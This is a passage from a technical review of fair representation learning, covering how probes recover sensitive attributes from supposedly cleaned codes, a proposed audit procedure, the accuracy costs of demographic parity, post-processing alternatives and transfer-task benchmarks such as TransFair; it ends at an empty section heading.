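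1. For each method and dataset, the program split the people into training and test sets 15 times.
2. On each split it tried 100 settings of the method and kept the one that best predicted the label, with the fairness penalty switched off.
3. It retrained the method with eleven penalty weights $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, where the objective is $(1-\gamma)$ times the label loss plus $\gamma$ times the fairness loss.
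4. It extracted the activations of the network's second-to-last layer as the code.
5. The automated search trained on the codes of the training people and tried to predict $s$ for the test people.

The experiment took about 225,000 fits of the fairness methods and 110,000 fits of probes. The design implies 7,920 sets of codes, or about 14 probes per set.

The fair autoencoder, Moyer and colleagues' autoencoder and two models with binary codes all add noise or round their codes. At high penalty weights, predictions of $s$ from these codes were close to chance on both accuracy and a ranking measure. The other four methods are deterministic, and the search predicted $s$ from their codes well above chance at many or all weights. One of these, Deep Domain Confusion, uses an MMD penalty like the fair autoencoder's but adds no noise. The two differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive,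 but it fits the theorem that a deterministic one-to-one network can't remove information.

The 2013 prototype method was one of the four whose codes leaked the sensitive attribute. Cerrato and colleagues point out that the software package they used always returns the same continuous code for a given input, whereas the original paper appears to describe a discrete, random code.

Some of the leaky models still made fair decisions. On COMPAS, an adversarially trained classifier gave the two groups similar rates of positive predictions, even though its codes revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues attribute this to weak label prediction. When $s$ and $y$ correlate, a model that predicts $y$ badly also tends to treat the groups alike, whatever its codes contain. A probe is therefore still needed to check the codes for $s$, even when the parity gap on one task is small.

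### Why the 2018 and 2024 results differ

The weaker set of probes found the larger leak, so probe strength can't explain the difference. The codes themselves must have differed.

The penalty weight most likely explains why the results differ. Moyer and colleagues tested one version of the fair autoencoder, tuned on a validation set, whose codes predicted income with 84.2% accuracy. Cerrato and colleagues found little leakage only at high weights, and at $\gamma=1$ the label loss has no influence. Both results can be right if leakage is high at the weights where the codes are most useful and drops only once they have lost much of their value. Plotting leakage against label accuracy for the same set of codes, with one point per weight, would settle the matter.

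Sampling may also affect how much of the sensitive attribute can be recovered, because a single noisy draw from the encoder reveals less about the attribute than the mean does. Louizos and colleagues used draws. Moyer and colleagues write only that they probed "generated latent codes", which could be draws or means.

The choice of layer could have lowered the 2024 figures. In the original model, the label classifier is a logistic regression on the code, so the second-to-last layer is the code. If a version of the model has extra layers between the code and the prediction, its second-to-last layer is computed from the code, so it can't contain more information about $s$ than the code does, and it may contain less. If it contains less, a vendor who receives the code would have more information about $s$ than the automated search had.

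### Biased images and a split code

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 models on data whose biases they controlled. One dataset showed handwritten digits on a blue or red background. The label was whether the digit was even, and $s$ was the background colour. The other was Adult, with $s$ marking whether a person falls in a chosen age range. The only variational method they tested was the Flexibly Fair VAE, which stores $s$ in a separate variable so that the producer can drop it. They compared it with two adversarial methods, LAFTR and CFair, and with ordinary networks that had no fairness measures.

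After training, they froze each model and trained a small network to predict $s$ from its codes. For the Flexibly Fair VAE, they used only the part of the code meant to be free of $s$. The table gives the results for training sets in which both values of $s$ were equally common. The test sets were also balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | Adult, age 25–43 or not | Digits, background colour |
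|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fully connected network | 66% | 91% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | not tested | 56% |
| CFair | 54% | 100% |
| LAFTR, four variants | 52–60% | 99–100% |
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 93% | 100% |

On the digits, the background colour could be recovered almost perfectly from the codes of all the fairness methods, while an ordinary convolutional network mostly discarded it. Colour doesn't indicate whether a digit is even, so a network trained only to classify digits doesn't need to keep it. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the fairness methods gave fairer predictions mainly because their loss functions balance the groups, and that they removed little of the sensitive information.

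The Flexibly Fair VAE did worst on Adult, with probe scores between 92% and 98% across all versions of the data. An autoencoder's code has to keep enough information to rebuild each record, including age, so dropping one variable from the code removes age only if the independence penalty has kept it out of the others. Reddy and colleagues found that training became unstable when they raised that penalty, and they used weights of at most 100. They also chose the best setting separately for each column of their tables, so the probe score and fairness scores in the same row may come from different codes.

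Some of the low probe scores are weaker evidence of removal than they look. In one version of Adult, only 1% of the people in the training set belonged to the smaller group. The probe was trained on that same set, so it makes the fewest errors by guessing "smaller group" only when a code is at least 99 times as common in that group as in the larger one. Such a probe can score 50% on a balanced test set even when the codes leak heavily. LAFTR and CFair scored 52% to 55% in that version, which is therefore weak evidence that the attribute was removed. The Flexibly Fair VAE's 92% is strong evidence of a leak, because the probe reached it despite the imbalanced training set.

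### What accuracy hides

When the groups differ in size, every accuracy figure in this section can understate how much information the codes contain about the sensitive attribute. The Adult dataset is 67.5% men, so the best guess for a code is "woman" only if the code is at least $0.675/0.325=2.08$ times as common among women as among men. If no code reaches that ratio, the best probe's accuracy stays at 67.5%, the same as for a probe given only the income label.

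Much bigger leaks can go undetected in this way. Suppose the code is 0 for every woman and 48% of the men, and 1 for the other 52%. Everyone with a code of 1 is then a man, while guessing the sex of someone with a code of 0 is right half the time. Overall accuracy is still 67.5%. Yet a vendor who approves everyone with a code of 1 would approve 52% of the men and none of the women.

That is the worst case for Adult. In general, if the smaller group has a share $p$ of the population, probe accuracy can stay at the level of a constant guess while some vendor's demographic parity gap is as large as

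$$1-\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is zero for groups of equal size, 71 percentage points for a group that makes up 22.5% of the population, and 97 points for one that makes up 3%.

These leaks show up in other measures. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "man" than a randomly chosen woman, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on both AUC and balanced accuracy, whatever the sizes of the groups. Log loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the person's true sex. Always predicting the population shares of men and women gives a log loss of 0.91 bits on Adult, and any reduction from that is a lower bound on the mutual information between the codes and sex.

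The table shows what the best possible probe would score on five imaginary codes for Adult.

| What the code contains | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC | Log loss improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about sex | 67.5% | 50.0% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| The income label | 67.5% | 59.9% | 0.60 | 0.04 bits |
| One number, with group means half a standard deviation apart | 68.2% | 59.9% | 0.64 | 0.04 bits |
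| The code that identifies 52% of men | 67.5% | 75.9% | 0.76 | 0.26 bits |
| Sex itself | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 bits |

Balanced accuracy relates directly to decisions, since a score of $b$ means that a vendor could produce a parity gap of $2b-1$. AUC is useful for comparing papers because it needs no cut-off. Log loss connects to the theory, but it penalizes overconfidence, so a probe that ranks people well can still have a log loss above 0.91 bits if its probabilities are too extreme. The probe should therefore be recalibrated on separate data first.

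Papers still often report probe accuracy without a baseline. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) lists 67% on Adult for the variational fair autoencoder, a figure copied from earlier papers. Moyer and colleagues had measured 88.2% seven years before. The paper reports 62% for its own method. If $s$ is sex, always answering "man" would score higher than 62%, so the low figure is due to the probe or the test set and can't show better privacy. The paper's table doesn't include the score for a constant guess.

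### Audits from 2026

Newer audits use better measures, mostly on other kinds of codes. *FairSplit* (2026) divides image embeddings into a "fair" part and a "sensitive" part and reports balanced accuracy. On embeddings from the image model CLIP, linear probes scored 50% to 64% on the fair part. A network with two hidden layers recovered $s$ from the fair part in every setting. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a study of race in language-model representations of clinical text, likewise warns that a low probe score doesn't guarantee protection against stronger attackers.

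Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested fair normalizing flows, which use reversible networks to make the groups' code distributions match. They trained five probes (logistic regression, boosted trees and three neural networks) on people the encoder had not seen, and reported the highest AUC. They also ran the probes separately among people with the same label. The table shows their results on versions of the datasets with half of the positive examples removed from the group with the lower base rate.

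| Dataset | Ordinary network, everyone | Matched codes, everyone | Ordinary network, same label | Matched codes, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Across the whole population, matching the groups' code distributions removed most of the recoverable information about $s$. Among people with the same label, a probe could still recover $s$ from the matched codes, and on three datasets it did so better than from an ordinary network's codes. When the groups have different base rates, matching their overall distributions forces their distributions within each label to differ, as also happens with an MMD penalty that compares whole groups.

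Vendors often have labels that could help them recover the sensitive attribute from the codes. A bank, for example, knows which of its past borrowers repaid. Someone at the bank who also knew the sex of a few thousand of them could train a probe to predict sex from the codes and the repayment record together. This probe might work far better than the one the producer used to approve the codes.

On chest X-rays, Parikh and colleagues reduced the AUC for sex from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64, so codes from images again retained more of the sensitive attribute than codes from tables. The choice of probe made little difference on most of the tabular data. On COMPAS, though, logistic regression scored 0.52 on the matched codes, close enough to chance to pass as successful removal, while boosted trees scored 0.56.

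### An audit procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a producer who wants to know how much a set of codes reveals before releasing it.

1. **Probe what the vendor will receive.** If vendors get one random draw per person, the auditor should test one draw. If they get means, or can ask for the same person's code repeatedly, the auditor should test means or averages of many draws. Tang and colleagues found that going from 3 to 10 hidden layers raised their attackers' accuracy by only around 1%, and that reducing the variance of the noise made the attribute easier to recover.
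2. **Set aside new people.** The auditor needs one group for training the probes, one for choosing among them and one for the final score, none of whom helped to train the encoder. An encoder may treat its own training people differently, so a probe trained on their codes can fail on other people even when those people's codes leak.
3. **Run controls.** A probe trained on randomly shuffled values of $s$ should score at chance. A probe given codes to which the auditor has added a weak, known trace of $s$ should detect it. If it doesn't, a null result on the real codes means little. Cerrato and colleagues similarly recommend testing methods on data whose true distributions are known.
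4. **Try several kinds of probe.** These should include logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks of different depths, preferably through an automated search. The auditor should first apply standard scaling, since that step alone has exposed leaks in adversarially trained codes. During training, the groups should have equal weight.
5. **Check whether more data would help.** The auditor trains the best probe on a quarter, a half and all of the available people. If the AUC is still rising, a vendor with a larger dataset could recover more. On Communities and Crime, Parikh and colleagues had only 199 people for training their probes.
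6. **Repeat the test with the label.** The probe gets the true label along with the code, or the auditor runs it separately within each label. Any other columns that vendors already hold belong in this test as well.
7. **Report AUC, balanced accuracy and log loss, with error bars.** For groups of $n_0$ and $n_1$ people in the test set, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about $\sqrt{(n_0+n_1+1)/(12\,n_0n_1)}$. With 9,765 test people from Adult, this is 0.006, so an AUC of 0.52 is a detectable leak. With 200 people from German Credit, 55 of them in the smaller group, it is 0.046, and even an AUC of 0.58 could be chance.
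8. **Look for people whom the code exposes completely.** If a code identified one woman in fifty with certainty and revealed nothing about anyone else, its AUC would be only 0.51. The auditor should therefore also report how many people the probe classifies with, say, 95% confidence, and how often it is right about them.
9. **Plot leakage against usefulness.** The auditor repeats the whole test for several penalty weights and several random seeds, and shows label accuracy beside each leakage score. Codes that pass only at weights where they no longer predict anything have not solved the producer's problem.

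The producer should decide on an acceptable AUC before running the probes, because it is easy to justify any result afterward. Passing means that these probes, with this much data, did not exceed that AUC. A later probe can recover more of the attribute, as happened with the 2015 model.

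## What does removing the attribute cost in accuracy?

When two groups have different base rates, no predictor can give them equal rates of positive predictions without making mistakes. Zhao and Gordon proved a lower limit on those mistakes. On the Adult dataset, removing most of one neural network's demographic parity gap lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the network already made more errors than the limit requires. Accuracy can fall much more when many vendors have to use the same representation, or when the attribute is hard to separate from the useful signal, as in some medical images.

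### A lower limit on the errors

Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the two groups' base rates, $e_0$ and $e_1$ their error rates, and $r$ the share of each group that gets a positive prediction. If 31% of men are high earners and the predictor picks only 20% of men, it must be wrong about at least 11% of them. In general, $e_0\ge|b_0-r|$ and $e_1\ge|b_1-r|$. Demographic parity means that $r$ is the same in both groups, so

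$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|b_0-r|+|r-b_1|\;\ge\;|b_0-b_1|.$$

The proof uses only the rates of positive predictions and actual positives, so the limit holds for every code and every predictor, including one that uses the full record and $s$. The limit also implies that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates for fair codes.

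On Adult, the difference in base rates is $0.310-0.113=0.197$. A predictor with access to everyone's true income could reach the limit exactly with any $r$ between the two base rates, and the choice of $r$ determines how the errors are divided between the two groups.

| Positive predictions in each group | Error, men | Error, women | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
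| 21.15% | 9.85% | 9.85% | 9.85% |
| 31.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.4% |

Overall accuracy is highest when all the errors fall on women, because women are only a third of the data. A vendor who looks only at overall accuracy would see 93.6% and miss that a fifth of the predictions about women are wrong. The errors here are all false positives. If a positive prediction leads to a loan, these women get loans despite having negative true labels, which may or may not benefit them.

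If the predictor has a remaining parity gap $\Delta_{DP}$, the same argument gives

$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|b_0-b_1|-\Delta_{DP}.$$

For a code, we can replace the gap with the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of codes. If that distance is at most 3 percentage points, meaning that no set of codes is more than 3 points more common in one group than in the other, then any vendor who predicts income from the codes will have error rates for the two groups that add up to at least 16.7 points.

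The limit applies only to demographic parity. A perfect predictor satisfies both equalized odds and accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups. The limit also gives both groups equal weight regardless of size, so the overall error can still be very small if one group is tiny.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a more encouraging theorem about accuracy parity. The difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' codes, and the disagreement between the best prediction rules for the two groups. Matching the codes removes the second term. But the theorem covers every predictor, including one that always predicts "low income", whose error rate in each group is that group's base rate of high income. On Adult, these base rates differ by 19.7 points, so the theorem can never guarantee a smaller difference in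 error rates, while the ordinary network in the next table has a difference of only 11.5 points.

### What a neural network lost on Adult

Zhao and Gordon trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income. They then trained it again at four penalty weights, each time with an adversary trained to predict sex from the last hidden layer. The table gives their results, with the error for each sex calculated from the sums and differences they report.

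| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Error, men | Error, women | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no adversary | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 |

At a weight of 5, the network's parity gap fell by 83% and its accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced the gap by only another 0.4.

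The ordinary network's two error rates add up to 27.5 points, well above the lower limit of 19.7, so the theorem doesn't imply that parity would reduce its accuracy. In practice parity still reduces accuracy, but only slightly, because changing an uncertain prediction does little harm. If a woman has a 45% chance of being a high earner, switching her prediction from "low" to "high" raises the chance of an error from 45% to 55%. If her income were known with certainty, switching the correct prediction would raise that chance from 0% to 100%.

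A crude way to shrink a parity gap is to ignore the model for a random share of people and predict "low income" for them. Shrinking the gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 this way would mean discarding 83% of the network's predictions and would raise its error to about 23%, which is far worse than the adversary's result. However, the adversary's results don't include a new probe for sex, so they only show how much accuracy was lost by shrinking the parity gap on one task. Removing sex from the code may reduce accuracy more.

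### Accuracy of the variational models

The 2015 experiments by Louizos and colleagues don't show a clear loss of accuracy from using the fair autoencoder. On Adult, the 2013 prototype method had both the highest label accuracy and the smallest parity gap, although its codes still revealed sex. On German Credit, adding the MMD penalty reduced the gap and left accuracy about the same. On Heritage Health, every model predicted "no hospital stay" for everyone, so the results can't show whether removing age lowers accuracy.

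In Moyer and colleagues' tests on Adult, the codes from all three methods predicted income almost as accurately as the ordinary network in the table above (83.1% to 84.2%, against 84.3%). But a probe could still predict sex from all three sets of codes, so these results show only how accurate the codes are after partial removal.

On Adult, always guessing the more common income class is right 75.2% of the time, and a network without any fairness penalty reached 85.6% in the comparison of penalties described earlier. Learning from the data therefore adds about ten points of accuracy, and a method that loses one point loses about a tenth of that gain. On German Credit the gain is too small to measure such a loss, because the best method beat a constant guess by 2.5 points, or five people in a test set of 200.

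In the experiment described earlier, Cerrato and colleagues also recorded accuracy and fairness at each penalty weight, which gives the broadest comparison of the methods. They averaged the parity gap over 100 cut-offs so that the results wouldn't depend on a single one. The fair autoencoder, the prototype method, the adversarial classifier and the other methods traded accuracy for parity about equally well. The main exception was on COMPAS, where the adversarial classifier did better than the rest but made fair decisions mostly at high penalty weights. If the methods are this similar, a producer has little reason to choose between them on accuracy, and leakage matters more to the choice.

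All these comparisons may understate the loss for a real lender, because they measure a penalised neural network against a similar network without the penalty or against the other methods. On tables of personal data, the most accurate model is often a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. A lender who switched from one of those to a classifier on codes would also lose the difference in accuracy between the two types of model.

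### Adjusting the predictions instead

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the main alternative, post-processing. In post-processing, the user trains the most accurate model available without considering fairness, then sets a separate cut-off for each group.

For demographic parity, one can work out the best cut-offs directly. The cheapest decisions to change are those about people close to the 50% mark. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the user should raise the men's cut-off $c_m$ and lower the women's cut-off $c_w$ while keeping

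$$\pi_m\,(2c_m-1)=\pi_w\,(1-2c_w),$$

where $\pi_m$ and $\pi_w$ are the groups' population shares, until the two groups' rates are equal. With Adult's shares, a men's cut-off of 57% goes with a women's cut-off of 36%. The women's cut-off moves twice as far because changing the rate for the smaller group by one point affects half as many people.

Cruz and Hardt studied a relaxed form of equalized odds instead, in which true and false positive rates may differ between groups by at most $r$. They argue that earlier comparisons with post-processing were flawed because researchers compared methods built on different underlying models, and because they compared post-processing at exactly $r=0$ with methods that only approximately satisfied equalized odds. Their procedure avoids both problems.

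1. On each dataset, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method.
2. They "unprocessed" every model by choosing the group cut-offs that maximise accuracy, with no fairness condition. This reveals how good the model's underlying scores are.
3. They picked the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data.
4. They post-processed that one model to every level of $r$, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

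They repeated this in 11 settings, for 11,000 models in total. Five of the six datasets came from a large US census survey, with race as $s$, and the other came from a medical expenditure survey. At every level of $r$, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. The 2013 prototype method could produce fair predictions, but "at a steep accuracy cost". On the census tasks, none of its models was close enough to the best trade-offs to appear in the plots that enlarge that region.

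Theory gives a reason to expect this result. If a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, post-processing them is close to optimal among all predictors that satisfy equalized odds. Counterexamples exist, but Cruz and Hardt found no sign of them in their data, perhaps because gradient boosting estimates the true probabilities well on tabular data.

The study leaves the question open for variational codes because it included no variational methods, images or text, and didn't test demographic parity. Like the 2015 encoder, post-processing needs every applicant's $s$, which Zhao and Gordon note is often unavailable at decision time. It also explicitly applies different cut-offs to men and women. Most importantly, whoever sets the cut-offs has to want fair decisions, and a producer can't post-process the predictions of a vendor it doesn't control.

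### What honest vendors pay

McNamara and colleagues use the term "cost of mistrust" for the loss this protection causes, compared with having a single trusted party that may use $s$ solve the fairness problem directly. In a later paper, *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) argue that cleaning the data solves a different problem from fair classification. It restricts vendors who would discriminate, but its drawback is that it restricts every other vendor in the same way.

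The accuracy lost depends heavily on the number of tasks. *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse* (Maio and Chaintreau, 2020) separates the accuracy lost by making decisions fair from the accuracy lost by keeping the attribute secret. In their model, a publisher hides individual differences by giving several people the same code, so vendors must treat those people alike. With 100 men and 100 women, the attribute stays secret if each man shares a code with a different woman.

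Suppose there is one vendor, whose label is positive for 30 of the 100 men and 11 of the 100 women. The publisher can pair 11 positive men with the 11 positive women, and 70 negative men with 70 negative women. That leaves 19 mismatched pairs, and the vendor makes one error in each, for an overall error rate of 9.5%. Zhao and Gordon's limit gives the same figure for groups of equal size, so keeping the attribute secret adds no error beyond what parity already requires.

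Now suppose ten vendors have unrelated yes-or-no labels, each positive for half the people. The chance that at least one of the 100 women matches a given man on all ten labels is only about 9%. Most man-woman pairs will disagree on several labels, and each disagreement causes an error for one vendor. Yet each vendor alone could have satisfied parity with few errors, since its label is about equally common among men and women.

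Maio and Chaintreau propose publishing more detailed codes, chosen so that each vendor's most profitable decision is also a fair one. In their model, this gives vendors exponentially more utility than any code that keeps the attribute secret. The proposal assumes that the publisher knows how vendors make money and that no vendor wants to discriminate for its own sake, so unlike a code that keeps the attribute secret, it doesn't protect against vendors who do. The size of the gain also depends on assuming that the vendors' tasks are unrelated. Real labels such as income, repayment and employment overlap, so one code can serve them with less loss of accuracy.

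### Can removal be both effective and harmless?

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ask whether removing the attribute makes sense when the goal is the best possible accuracy for every group. This is the usual goal in medicine, where it is hard to defend making diagnosis worse for one group to equalise the results.

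They divide an image into features $x_d$ that the disease causes and features $x_s$ that the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, $x_d$ would be the lesion and $x_s$ the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if $x_s$ adds nothing to the prediction of $y$ once $x_d$ is known. Three mechanisms can make it biased:

- **Presentation:** the disease looks different in the two groups, for instance because doctors diagnose one group later.
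- **Prevalence:** the disease is more common in one group.
- **Annotation:** doctors label the same condition differently in the two groups.

Let $u$ be the representation that an ordinary network learns and $z$ the fair code. Removal is *effective* if it takes out something that the ordinary network would have stored in training, and *harmless* if the code loses nothing useful for predicting the label at test time:

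$$I_{\text{train}}(s;u)>I_{\text{train}}(s;z)=0,\qquad I_{\text{test}}(y;z)=I_{\text{test}}(y;x_d,x_s).$$

The proof that both can't hold when training and test data have the same distribution is short.

1. Assume that an ordinary network keeps only the features it needs. On unbiased training data it needs only $x_d$, so it stores no information about $s$. If removal is effective, the training data must therefore be biased.
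2. A code that is independent of $s$ can use only $x_d$, so $I(y;z)\le I(y;x_d)$.
3. By the chain rule, $I(y;x_d,x_s)=I(y;x_d)+I(y;x_s\mid x_d)$. If removal is harmless, the last term must be zero at test time, which means that the test data are unbiased.
4. Data with the same distribution can't be biased in training and unbiased at test time.

Step 2 is too strong. In the working-hours example, the code subtracts each group's average, so it uses sex but is still independent of it. Suppose doctors call a blood value abnormal when it is far below the average for the patient's sex, and that this happens equally often in both sexes. The dataset is biased under the definition above, because the same value means different things for men and women. Yet a code that stores the distance from the patient's group average can be independent of sex and lose no accuracy. An ordinary network could well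 store sex to make this adjustment, and removing it would then be effective and harmless.

The conclusion does hold whenever the label $y$ correlates with $s$, provided that $s$ adds no information about $y$ beyond what the record contains. If the code keeps all the record's information about $y$, then $s$ adds no information about $y$ once the code is known. If the code is also independent of $s$, then $y$ must be independent of $s$, which contradicts the correlation. This argument doesn't depend on how the code is produced, so it applies to variational autoencoders as much as to adversarial training.

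### The 660 medical-imaging runs

Jones and colleagues tested their theory on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, with sex, age, race or skin type as $s$. This gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and created three biased versions. For half of the positive cases in one group, they blurred the images (presentation bias), deleted the cases (prevalence bias) or relabelled them as healthy (annotation bias).

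The researchers trained an ordinary network and two adversarial removal methods on each of the four versions, with five random seeds, for 660 runs in all. One removal method makes the groups' representations alike overall, and the other makes them alike among people with the same label. They tested every network on unaltered images. They did not try a variational method.

| Training data | Effect of removal on accuracy, compared with an ordinary network |
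|---|---|
| Unaltered | none or negative for both groups, in all 11 combinations |
| Blurred cases | better for the affected group where $s$ is easy to see in the images |
| Deleted cases | little benefit |
| Mislabelled cases | little benefit |

The table shows results for the method that compares whole groups, but the other method showed the same trends. On unaltered data, where test and training images came from the same distribution, removing the attribute never clearly improved accuracy.

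Removing $s$ did the least harm where $s$ was most visible in the images, and substantially reduced accuracy for both groups where it was hard to see. Jones and colleagues measured visibility by the AUC of a classifier trained to predict $s$. Across the three kinds of bias, the rank correlation between visibility and the change in accuracy was 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the affected group. They suggest that a faint attribute is harder to separate from the signs of disease, so the network removes both.

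That explanation is plausible, but the data are also consistent with others. The six combinations with the most visible attributes all used chest X-rays, while the other five used skin or retina images from much smaller datasets. Removal may work better on X-rays, or with more training data.

### When removal raises accuracy

Removing $s$ can improve predictions when $s$ only makes the task harder. On the Yale B face photographs, Louizos and colleagues raised accuracy in identifying people from 78% to 84.6% while removing information about the lighting. An earlier neural network with an MMD penalty had reached 82%. Some of the gain probably didn't come from removing lighting, because the 78% came from logistic regression on the raw images, whereas the fair autoencoder also learned new features. They didn't report the accuracy of the same autoencoder without removing lighting, which would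 have been the fairest comparison.

Louizos and colleagues tested their fair autoencoder on Amazon reviews when the product category changed between training and use. The model learned from labelled reviews of one category, such as books, and predicted whether reviews in another were positive. Its accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% across 12 pairs of categories. It beat an adversarial method on nine pairs, was at most 0.7 percentage points behind on the other three, and was about two points better on average. Louizos and colleagues caution that removing the category completely doesn't guarantee better predictions.

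The blurred X-rays are a similar case, because the link between group and image quality existed only in the training data. Scarce data may be another case. Jones and colleagues accept that a network trained on too little data may pick up irrelevant information about $s$, and that a removal penalty could then be a useful constraint.

Cruz and Hardt also saw some fairness methods beat ordinary gradient boosting on test accuracy. They suggest these methods may have benefited from more computing time, since one took ten times as long to train. They cite research in which fairness constraints improved learning from mislabelled data about rare groups. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best unprocessed accuracy came from a fairness method. But a user can keep those better scores and still choose the level of fairness afterwards by unprocessing the model and then post-processing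 it.

### When the labels are biased

Every accuracy figure above is calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women who apply for loans would repay. Loan officers approve every man who would repay and a fifth of the men who would not, but only four fifths of the women who would repay and none of the women who would not. Their records then show approval rates of 60% for men and 40% for women, as in the example at the start.

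A predictor that identifies exactly who would repay has no parity gap. Scored against the officers' records, however, it appears wrong about 10% of the men and 10% of the women. These error rates add up to 20 points, exactly Zhao and Gordon's limit. The measured loss of accuracy here comes from correcting the officers' mistakes, which is what the lender needs. A predictor that copies the officers scores 100% on the records but is wrong about 10% of applicants.

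McNamara and colleagues note that demographic parity may be more suitable than error-based measures when past decisions are biased, because it doesn't depend on those decisions. But a lender can't determine from its records alone whether its labels are biased. The records would look the same if 60% of the men and 40% of the women really would repay, and in that case the loss in accuracy would be real.

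Removing $s$ also doesn't necessarily recover the truth when labels are biased. In the runs with mislabelled cases, Jones and colleagues trained on biased labels and tested on the original ones, and removal still brought little benefit. A producer can rarely run this test on its own data because it requires unbiased labels, and a producer with enough of those could train on them directly.

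## Do decisions made from the code stay fair on new tasks and in new populations?

Zemel and colleagues promised in 2013 that cleaned codes would turn "any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". This is true for demographic parity if the codes are exactly independent of $s$ and the vendor's applicants come from the same population as the producer's data. In practice, codes leak information about $s$, some vendors need a different kind of fairness, and populations change. Most published tests can't detect these problems because they use the same label used to train the encoder.

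### Why testing on one task rewards a one-bit code

Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, explain why such a test can't distinguish a code that holds a lot of information from one that holds almost none. For any code $z$ and a classifier $g$ that predicts the training label from it, each person's code can be replaced with the classifier's one-bit prediction, $g(z)$. A vendor who uses this bit as the prediction gets the same accuracy and parity gap as before, so the one-bit code scores just as well as the original.

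The one-bit code looks safer because it allows only four fixed rules (always yes, always no, copy the bit, reverse it), so the producer can check every decision a vendor might make. But it leaves out almost all of the record, so a vendor has little to work with when predicting anything else. Pouget and colleagues conclude that a producer who optimises for this test is just training one fair classifier, which doesn't require giving vendors codes.

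### The TransFair benchmark

Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark called TransFair to test codes on transfer tasks, whose labels the encoder never saw. They set four criteria for its datasets:

1. The dataset has enough people for training and testing, and at least one transfer task largely unrelated to the training task.
2. It has a standard sensitive attribute that is useful for predicting every label, but not too useful. An ordinary model with no fairness aim should have a parity gap of 5 to 50 percentage points.
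3. The transfer labels are related to the training label to varying degrees. The measure is the share of people for whom the two labels match.
4. The tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. An ordinary model should be 70% to 90% accurate and beat a constant guess by more than 5 points.

One dataset covers 183,896 working Californians from a 2014 census survey, with sex as $s$. The other has 218,415 records from the Heritage Health data, with age (split at 60) as $s$. The first row for each dataset is the training label.

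| Label | Matches training label | Ordinary model's parity gap (points) | Ordinary model's accuracy | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Census:** income above $50,000 | 100% | 6.5 | 80.0% | 64.2% |
| Earnings | 86.3% | 6.6 | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 5.5 | 80.1% | 54.7% |
| Travel time to work | 59.3% | 6.6 | 72.7% | 59.5% |
| Weeks worked | 54.5% | 5.4 | 82.1% | 73.0% |
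| **Health:** any score on an index of serious illnesses | 100% | 35.8 | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| Metabolic conditions | 70.3% | 39.4 | 78.4% | 65.1% |
| Neurological conditions | 63.3% | 24.2 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Joint conditions | 61.9% | 17.4 | 79.4% | 67.9% |
| Miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 20.1 | 78.4% | 61.9% |

The matching column is only a rough guide. Two unrelated labels match 50% of the time only if at least one is evenly split. If each is positive for 30% of people, they match 58% of the time.

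Pouget and colleagues tested five methods: Moyer and colleagues' variational predictor, Gupta and colleagues' contrastive method, fair normalizing flows, the tree-based method FARE, and sIPM-LFR, which penalises a learned distance between the groups' codes. They trained each encoder using only the training label to define what information was useful. Then, for each label, they trained a small neural network on the finished codes.

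All five methods did reasonably well on labels closely related to the training label, such as earnings and metabolic conditions, but much worse on weakly related ones, such as weeks worked and miscellaneous conditions. On the health data, some of the supposedly fair codes led to larger parity gaps than the ordinary model did. FARE achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and parity on every label when it trained directly on that label, so the labels were not too hard. FARE did best on the training labels, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on some others, such as travel time. The health results are more informative than the census results, because the ordinary models' gaps on the census data were only 5 to 7 points, which left little unfairness to remove.

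### How a cleaned code can widen the gap

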